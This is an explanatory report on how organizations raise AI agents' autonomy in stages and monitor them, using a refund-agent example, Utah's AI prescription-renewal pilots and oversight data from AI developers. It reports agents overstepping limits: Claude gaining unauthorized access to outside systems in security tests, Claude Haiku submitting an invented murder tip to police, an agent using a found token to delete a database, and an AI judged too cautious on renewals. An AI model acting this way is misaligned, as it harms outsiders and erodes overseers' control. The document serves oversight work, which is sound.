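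The shop can easily test the agent on past claims because it already has the decisions. But some of those decisions were wrong, so an employee has to read each disagreement before counting it against the agent. Many teams have little to compare their agents with. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Three-quarters of the teams they interviewed had no fixed set of test cases. Teams in several fields built a set gradually, starting with a few questions whose correct answers they knew and adding real cases after experts had reviewed them.

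The operations agent that recommends repairs to engineers works at the suggestion stage. A team can stay at that stage permanently if the person's part of the work is quick and most of the time saved comes from the agent finding the answer.

Removing approval can also change which requests come in, since customers may claim more small refunds once they notice that the shop pays them within seconds. The shop can't learn this from any stage where an employee still decides on refunds.

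### Employees first, then a few customers

Many teams release an agent to their own employees before customers to limit the harm from early errors. The developers Pan and colleagues interviewed also said that experts inside the company can correct mistakes. When agents served people outside the company, teams restricted them more tightly, for example by fixing the order of their actions and requiring approval at critical steps.

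However, employees are imperfect substitutes for customers because they know the products, describe problems in the company's own terms and have little reason to cheat. A refund agent that works perfectly for 200 employees has faced few, if any, false claims or prompt injections.

The next step is often to give the agent a small share of real customers. Suppose the shop handles 100 refunds a day, averaging $60, and a faulty update makes the agent pay one in ten of them twice. If the shop finds the fault three days later, when it checks its accounts, it will have lost about $1,800. If the update had reached only 5% of customers, the shop would have lost about $90.

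That saving depends on how the shop finds the fault. If it notices only after five customers have received double refunds, it loses $300 either way, and the small release only delays the loss from half a day to ten days. A small release contains harm best when the shop checks on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for complaints. A small release also doesn't limit the damage from a single action with wide reach. An agent that serves 5% of customers can still delete every customer's records if its credential allows it.

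Evidence also builds up more slowly. At five refunds a day, collecting 300 cases takes two months. The shop should choose the 5% at random, because an agent that gets only the simple claims will look better than it is.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent makes serious errors at a rate *p*, and reviewers would notice every one. The chance of seeing no error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

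(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 300 error-free cases support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". If reviewers find one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the agent needs about 470 cases to support "below 1%". With two errors, the 3 becomes 6.3.

Real reviewers miss errors. If they catch a share *d*, a clean record limits only the errors they would have caught, and the bound becomes

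*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*).

At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's trial with paid testers, 300 clean approvals support only "below about 7%".

| Catch rate | What 300 clean cases support | Clean cases needed for "below 1%" | Clean cases needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80% | Below 1.25% | 375 | 3,750 |
| 40% | Below 2.5% | 750 | 7,500 |
| 13.6% | Below about 7% | About 2,200 | About 22,000 |

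A team that hasn't measured its catch rate can't use this table. Even a measured rate is uncertain. If reviewers stop 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 67%. At that rate, 300 clean approvals support only the claim that the agent's error rate is below 1.5%.

The formula also assumes that the team chose the number of cases in advance. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. If the team starts a new batch after every failure and promotes the agent after the first clean batch, the agent has about a 45% chance of passing within 12 batches. Starting again is reasonable after a real repair, but a team that has restarted several times should require a longer clean record.

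Cases also have to be independent of each other and similar to future ones. The shop learns little about refunds for laptops from three hundred refunds for the same cracked kettle.

### Rules for the refund agent

The shop can connect this arithmetic to the cost of review. A check on a refund of size *L* pays only while *d* × *p* × *L* exceeds its cost *c*. A clean record of *n* approvals shows that *d* × *p*, the rate at which reviewers catch errors, is probably below 3/*n*. The shop can therefore stop checking refunds of that size when

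*n* > 3*L*/*c*.

If each check costs $1.50, this requires 120 clean approvals for refunds of up to $60 and 600 for refunds of up to $300. The 600 should all be for refunds over $60, because larger refunds may involve different customers and mistakes.

The catch rate no longer appears in this formula, which makes the formula easy to misuse. The result shows only that these reviewers weren't preventing enough loss to justify their cost. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the error rate could still be 3.7% after 600 clean approvals, an average loss of $11 on each $300 refund. In that case the shop should improve its reviews instead of dropping them. The rules below therefore require testing the reviewers before relying on their approvals.

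| Current stage | Rule for moving up |
|---|---|
| No action | Employees compare 100 live claims with their own decisions, and the shop fixes the cause of every serious error |
| Suggestion | Employees stop at least 40 of 50 planted errors |
| Action after approval | 120 clean approvals for refunds up to $60, and 600 for those between $60 and $300, over at least four weeks |
| Action with a sample reviewed | No more than one serious error in 1,200 sampled refunds |
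| Action within limits | No further stage, and employees keep reading a smaller sample |

A hundred cases are enough for the first move because an employee will still issue every refund afterwards. If a mistake affects 3% of claims, there is about a 95% chance that at least one example will appear among them. The four-week minimum makes it more likely that the approvals include weekends and the end of a month. If employees read 20 refunds a day, the 1,200 samples take 60 working days. If they catch 80% of errors and find one in that sample, this is evidence that the error rate is below about 0.5%.

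The shop has to define a serious error in advance, for example a second refund for the same order or a payment to the wrong card. Otherwise, someone who wants to give the agent more autonomy can always call an error minor. The shop should count wrongly refused refunds separately, since an agent could avoid payment errors by refusing every request.

Under these strict rules, an agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong has almost no chance of 600 clean approvals, so it would keep needing approval for large refunds. By applying the formula for records with errors, the shop could still let the agent pay small refunds without approval, because a 2% error rate on a $60 refund costs less than the check.

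### Prescription renewals in Utah

A detailed public example from health care comes from Utah, where the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain state rules so that a company can test an AI system. Since January 2026, patients have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The system checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the medicine's label and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and it passes complex cases to a physician.

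Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyzes escalated cases every quarter.

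The plan for these reviews lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the second phase, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. Without a pass mark, the state can consider how serious each disagreement was, but nobody outside can tell in advance what result would keep the system in its first phase.

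The phases are also small for judging rare harms. If physicians caught every dangerous renewal and found none among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Another 1,000 patients without a dangerous renewal would lower that upper limit to about 0.24%, or one patient in 400.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years, and that the state should have consulted the board first. State officials refused to suspend it because a physician was still approving every renewal. This review addresses the concern about unreviewed decisions in the first phase, but not the board's objection to later phases, when patients will receive medicines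 before a physician reviews the renewal.

Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents by about the third month, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When Doctronic's system and physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, which the state considered unlikely to harm ordinary users.

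Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI did not recommend renewal, physicians agreed 69% of the time and thought it was too cautious in the other 31%.

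Together these figures mean that the first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. More than half of the disagreements were about excessive caution, which takes up a physician's time but doesn't give a patient the wrong medicine, so the other 15% is not an error rate. The 9% of recommendations that physicians questioned is also mildly reassuring, since reviewers who approved everything automatically would have questioned almost none. The 97% comes from a weaker test than the 91%, because a renewal passes if either physician accepts it.

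The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. It also lists changes to the pilot, including removing one drug from the permitted list. Removing a drug reduces the AI's autonomy for that drug while the rest of the pilot can continue.

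The system was still in its first phase seven months after the start. One reason may be how the state counts cases. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement lists nine groups, so the first phase could take up to 2,250 requests. Nonalgorithmic also cites data published by KUER, a Utah radio station, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. That would average fewer than 70 completed renewals per group. Counting by group is slower but more informative, because an AI that is reliable with allergy tablets may not be reliable with blood thinners.

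Accounts of the second phase differ more seriously. Under the agreement, physicians review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic checks 10% of cases. If the company checked only 100 of 1,000 renewals and found no problems, the upper bound from that phase would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

### A rollout with pass marks

Utah's agreement with Legion, which covers psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, sets numerical thresholds. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree in more than 99%. The system has to pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. The fact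 sheet gives no results.

These thresholds are easy to check, but passing them is weaker evidence than it seems. A system passes the first with up to four disagreements in 250 requests, even though its true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6%. It passes the second with up to nine in 1,000, when its true rate could still be about 1.6%.

Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety. If physicians reviewing psychiatric renewals agree with each other only 91% of the time, even a good physician would fail a test that requires 98% agreement. A system could also reach 98% if the physicians approve almost everything. Separate limits for dangerous renewals and for excessive caution would be more informative, and planted errors would test whether the physicians catch mistakes.

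Utah is extending the approach to three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

But a proposed law would limit how autonomously such systems can act outside a pilot. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that Utah posted in November for its 2027 legislative session. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider judging the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Review would not count if it covered only a sample of outputs, happened afterwards, or was done by a clinician with too many cases or too little time.

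Under that definition, Doctronic's second and third phases would lack meaningful review, and the company could run them only under a temporary agreement with the state, even if it passed every test. The draft would also let patients sue whoever controls a system without meaningful review for malpractice, so moving up a stage would change who pays for a mistake.

### When to move an agent back

The evidence for a stage applies to a particular agent doing particular work. Four kinds of change should make a team reconsider it.

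After a serious incident, the team should restore approval for the kind of action involved and for any other action the same cause could affect. For less serious errors, it can set a threshold in advance. Suppose the shop reads 100 refunds a week, considers a 1% error rate acceptable, and restores approval whenever it finds four or more errors in a week. If the true rate is 1%, it will restore approval needlessly about once a year. If the true rate rises to 5%, it will notice within the first week about 73% of the time, provided the reviewers catch every error in the sample.

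**A new model version.** Model upgrades broke the operations agent's workflow, so its team kept older models running. Pan and colleagues explain that a team's instructions, surrounding software and tests can come to depend on how one model behaves. A new version therefore starts with no clean approvals of its own, and some of the old tests may no longer measure the right thing. The shop could let the old model keep paying refunds while the new one decides the same claims without acting. Employees would review every claim on which the two decisions differ, plus a sample of those on which they match, since both models can make the same mistake.

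Keeping an old model costs money, and its supplier may withdraw it. A team that depends on one should start testing the replacement before it has to switch.

**New tools.** If the shop gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit, only that tool needs to start at an early stage. But the shop should test the tools together, because the agent could refund a kettle and then issue store credit for the same purchase.

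**A different mix of cases** can raise an agent's error rate even when the agent and its instructions stay the same. Suppose a shop's agent gets 6% of electronics refunds wrong and 0.5% of all others. When electronics make up 5% of refunds, its overall error rate is about 0.8%. If the shop expands and electronics grow to 40%, the rate rises to 2.7%. The shop can catch this early by comparing each month's mix with the mix in its test cases.

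Companies may also tighten approval after incidents whose cause is disputed. In March 2026, news reports about outages on Amazon's retail site described plans to add "controlled friction" and have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements. Both accounts could be partly right if the reports described a proposal or stricter enforcement of existing rules, such as the peer review Amazon required after the AWS outage of December 2025.

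A rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes would be hard to apply. When engineers use AI for most of their code, nearly every change would need sign-off, and senior engineers would become the bottleneck. A rule based on what a change affects, such as requiring sign-off for anything that touches the checkout page, would cover fewer changes. It would also stop a harmful change without anyone having to work out whether a person or an AI wrote it.

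## Watching agents that run without approval

When an agent no longer waits for approval, its team has to notice mistakes soon enough to stop or undo them. A person can interrupt the agent while it works, the agent can stop to ask a question, software can monitor the agent's logs and send alerts, or someone can review the finished work. At the online shop, each of these methods needs different records and a different person to act on them.

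| Kind of oversight | What to record | Who acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interruption | The agent's current step and its next one | An employee following the conversation | Within seconds |
| The agent's question | The question, the facts behind it, the answer and who gave it | An employee, or the customer for a question of fact | Before the customer gives up |
| Logs with alerts | Every tool call, its result, and the rule or person that allowed it | An employee on duty who can stop the agent | Within minutes for payments |
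| Review of finished work | The customer's request, the result and the evidence for it | An employee who knows the refund policy | While the shop can still correct the result |

How quickly a team needs to catch an agent's mistake depends on how long the action stays reversible. Railway's customers now have 48 hours to restore a deleted database, so an alert read on the third day is too late. Catching a wrong refund quickly mainly prevents the next one.

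### Live interruption

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in around 9%. Experienced users also auto-approved actions more often. Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

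Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for the stop. These were the most common reasons.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
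| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The rising interruption rate suggests that many experienced users still watch the agent, because someone who isn't paying attention can't correct it mid-task. But only about a third of interruptions added context or a correction. If that share also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Stopping an agent because it seems stuck takes much less attention, since the user doesn't have to read its commands. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed noticed trouble this way.

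Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code's settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action, so the product's design may explain part of the change.

The figures also don't show whether people stopped the agent at the right moments. An interruption counts the same whether it comes just before the agent deletes the wrong folder or just after, and a failure to interrupt isn't counted at all. A team could learn more by taking the serious errors it discovers later and checking whether anyone interrupted the agent before each one.

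Interrupting an agent works poorly against a single fast action, such as the deletion at PocketOS. It works better when harm builds up gradually, as when an agent starts refunding the wrong list of orders. The stop command then has to cancel any refunds still waiting to run and halt any other agents the first one started. Otherwise the payments continue after the employee sees the conversation end.

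### Questions from the agent

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and takes these results as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. But the company warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before starting, may affect how often it stops.

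These questions can't replace approval points. Only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action, and an agent asks only if it recognizes that something is unclear. GPT-5 didn't ask before it changed the customer's name in Surge AI's test shop, and the agent at PocketOS used a token it had found instead of asking for access.

In customer service, the customer is often the wrong person to answer the agent's questions. A shop's agent can ask the customer which kettle arrived cracked, but it should ask an employee whether to make an exception to the refund policy. If the employee answers late, the customer waits longer, but the shop loses no money as long as the software makes the agent wait for a reply.

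The shop should also record how often employees' answers change what the agent does. If they accept the agent's preferred option 99% of the time, they may soon stop reading the questions.

### Logs, alerts and triage

Ordinary security logs show that a program started, a file changed or a computer tried to open a connection. They rarely show why. The logs that OpenAI collects from Codex can add the user's request, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and the connections that the network rules allowed or blocked. OpenAI uses them to investigate its own employees' agents in three steps:

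1. Security software on an employee's computer raises an alert that Codex has done something unusual.
2. An AI triage agent reads the Codex logs to find out what the employee asked for, what Codex did and who or what approved it.
3. The triage agent passes its analysis to the human security team, which separates expected behavior and harmless mistakes from activity that needs escalation.

Suppose an alert shows that Codex opened a file of passwords. That is normal if the employee asked it to replace an expired password, but alarming if the employee asked it to correct a spelling mistake. An investigator with only the ordinary logs would have to ask the employee what the task was.

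OpenAI's account shows how a company can organize this work but not how well the arrangement performs, because it gives no response times or error rates. Its triage also starts with an alert from security software, which is unlikely to flag an action that looks technically normal. A second refund for the same kettle would look like any other card payment, so the shop would need alerts based on its payment records, for example when an order receives two refunds or the hourly refund total reaches three times its usual level.

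An alert sent at night may go unread for hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a way to reduce that risk in the company's own tests. A classifier watches for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person can investigate without hurrying because the agent has already stopped. But every false alarm also ends a task, so this response suits rare and serious events better than events like an unusually large refund.

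Logs are useful only if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company had found them by scanning about 141,000 records of test runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company came across those runs in August, while preparing records for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

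Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Companies with fewer records can use the same two-step method, but they first need a complete list of where their agents run and what each can reach.

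### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, the model had to make up tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page had a form for tips about the case, and Claude filled it in as if it were a possible witness. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

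CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. That was 81 days after it was submitted. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

Anthropic writes that this and the other cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. The tip had little impact because it ended up in spam, not because Anthropic's monitoring caught it in time. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks looking for a nonexistent witness, and only Anthropic could have told them the witness wasn't real.

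The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the submission and the time it took to notify the police. A company should record these periods separately because they have different fixes. Better alerts speed up discovery, and giving a named person a deadline for contacting outsiders speeds up notification.

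Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", Bot Mutiny reports. According to Fortune, it is also changing its training to make such behavior less likely, has notified every government agency involved, and has briefed the White House.

Cutting off access is the strongest of these measures, because it works even if the new training fails. It also makes the tests less like real use, but a developer can accept that for a while. A shop that cut its agent off from the payment system would have to handle every refund by hand. It should decide in advance which powers to withdraw if its monitoring fails, and keep enough trained employees to take over that work.

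### Finished work as the new bottleneck

Reviewing an agent's finished work interrupts people less often than approving each step, but the amount of work can grow faster than the number of people able to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

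| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that reviewers had little extra time, although a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment.

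People at the company did more reviewing in total than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Their share only tripled, from 11% to 32%, but the total number of pull requests also tripled. For every 100 pull requests before the change, 11 of them unreviewed by a person, there were about 310 after it, about 99 of them unreviewed.

Human review also became slower. After the company set its goal, pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would.

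Other data suggest that review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with AI use and to 46% for the rest. This drop is weaker evidence, because agents tend to write longer changes, and comments per line can fall even if reviewers read just as carefully.

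People in open-source projects sometimes give the least scrutiny to the changes that seem to need it most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these pull requests, the ones from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Many reviewers now use AI to keep up. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Only 13% used it to decide which pull requests needed their attention. A team with too few reviewers to open every pull request may gain more from the second use, because explanations only help with the ones that reviewers open.

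He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, set targets for the coverage and depth of reviews, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The same advice would suit a shop or a clinic, although comparable figures on reviewers' workloads are lacking outside software. Automated tests can also check less in those settings. In the second phase of Utah's prescription pilot, for example, a physician has to judge each renewal afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the medicine.

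### What a revert rate can miss

Despite thinner reviews at the company in the study, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as AI use grew. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused a problem. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage.

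A stable revert rate can hide several kinds of harm:

- **More errors in total.** By the end of the study, developers' reverts had risen to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier number, while all pull requests had risen to 1.8 times. The share fell by about a fifth, but customers may have met 40% more faults serious enough to undo.
- **Errors nobody has noticed.** A developer reverts a change only after someone finds the problem, and fewer people were reading the code. A security hole can stay open for years without causing a revert.
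- **Errors fixed another way.** Developers often repair a fault with a new change, especially if later code already depends on the faulty part.
- **Damage outside the code.** Reverting a change that leaked customers' addresses stops the leak but doesn't bring the addresses back.
- **Code that becomes harder to change.** A program can pass every test while growing so complicated that each later repair takes longer.

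The shop would have the same problem if it judged its agent by the share of refunds it later took back. Customers who are refunded too little complain, but few who are refunded twice report it. A very low reversal rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that nobody is checking.

### Measures to track

A team can judge its monitoring by how quickly it finds errors, how quickly it stops them, how much it can undo and how many it misses. If an agent makes *e* errors a day that cost *L* each, the loss from a fault is roughly

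*e* × *L* × (*D* + *S*) × (1 − *u*),

where *D* is the time to detection in days, *S* the time from detection until the agent can no longer repeat the error, and *u* the share of the damage that the team undoes.

Suppose a faulty update makes the shop's agent duplicate ten $60 refunds a day. If the shop notices after three days, takes six hours to stop the agent and recovers 30% of the money, it loses about $1,365. If it noticed after one day, it would lose $525. Stopping the agent in three hours would save only about $50, so this shop should focus on better alerts. If an agent can delete a database in seconds, people can't notice and stop it in time, so the loss depends mainly on how much of the damage they can undo.

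| Measure | How the shop can count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the wrong refund until an employee knows about it | It leaves out errors that nobody has found |
| Time to stop | From then until the agent can't repeat the error | A fast stop during office hours may be slow at night |
| Share undone | Money recovered, divided by money wrongly paid | It ignores harm that money can't repair |
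| Serious errors found by sampling | Errors in a random sample that no alert had caught | A small sample contains few rare errors |

Average time to detection can rise when monitoring improves, because better monitoring can find older incidents. The January incident that Anthropic found in August had gone undetected for about seven months, so finding it would have raised the company's average. A manager who rewards a low average therefore gives employees a reason not to look for old errors.

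Random sampling shows roughly how many errors the alerts miss. Suppose employees read a random 20 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions and find three serious errors in 60 days. Since they read 1% of the actions, the agent probably made about 300 such errors. If the alerts caught 60 in the same period, they caught about one in five. With only three errors in the sample, the true total could be from about 60 to 880, so the shop would need a longer record before relying on these estimates. Even a rough estimate is a reason to check what the three errors had in common.

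The shop can measure how quickly it responds to a fault by planting a double refund on a test account at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long someone takes to notice and stop the agent.
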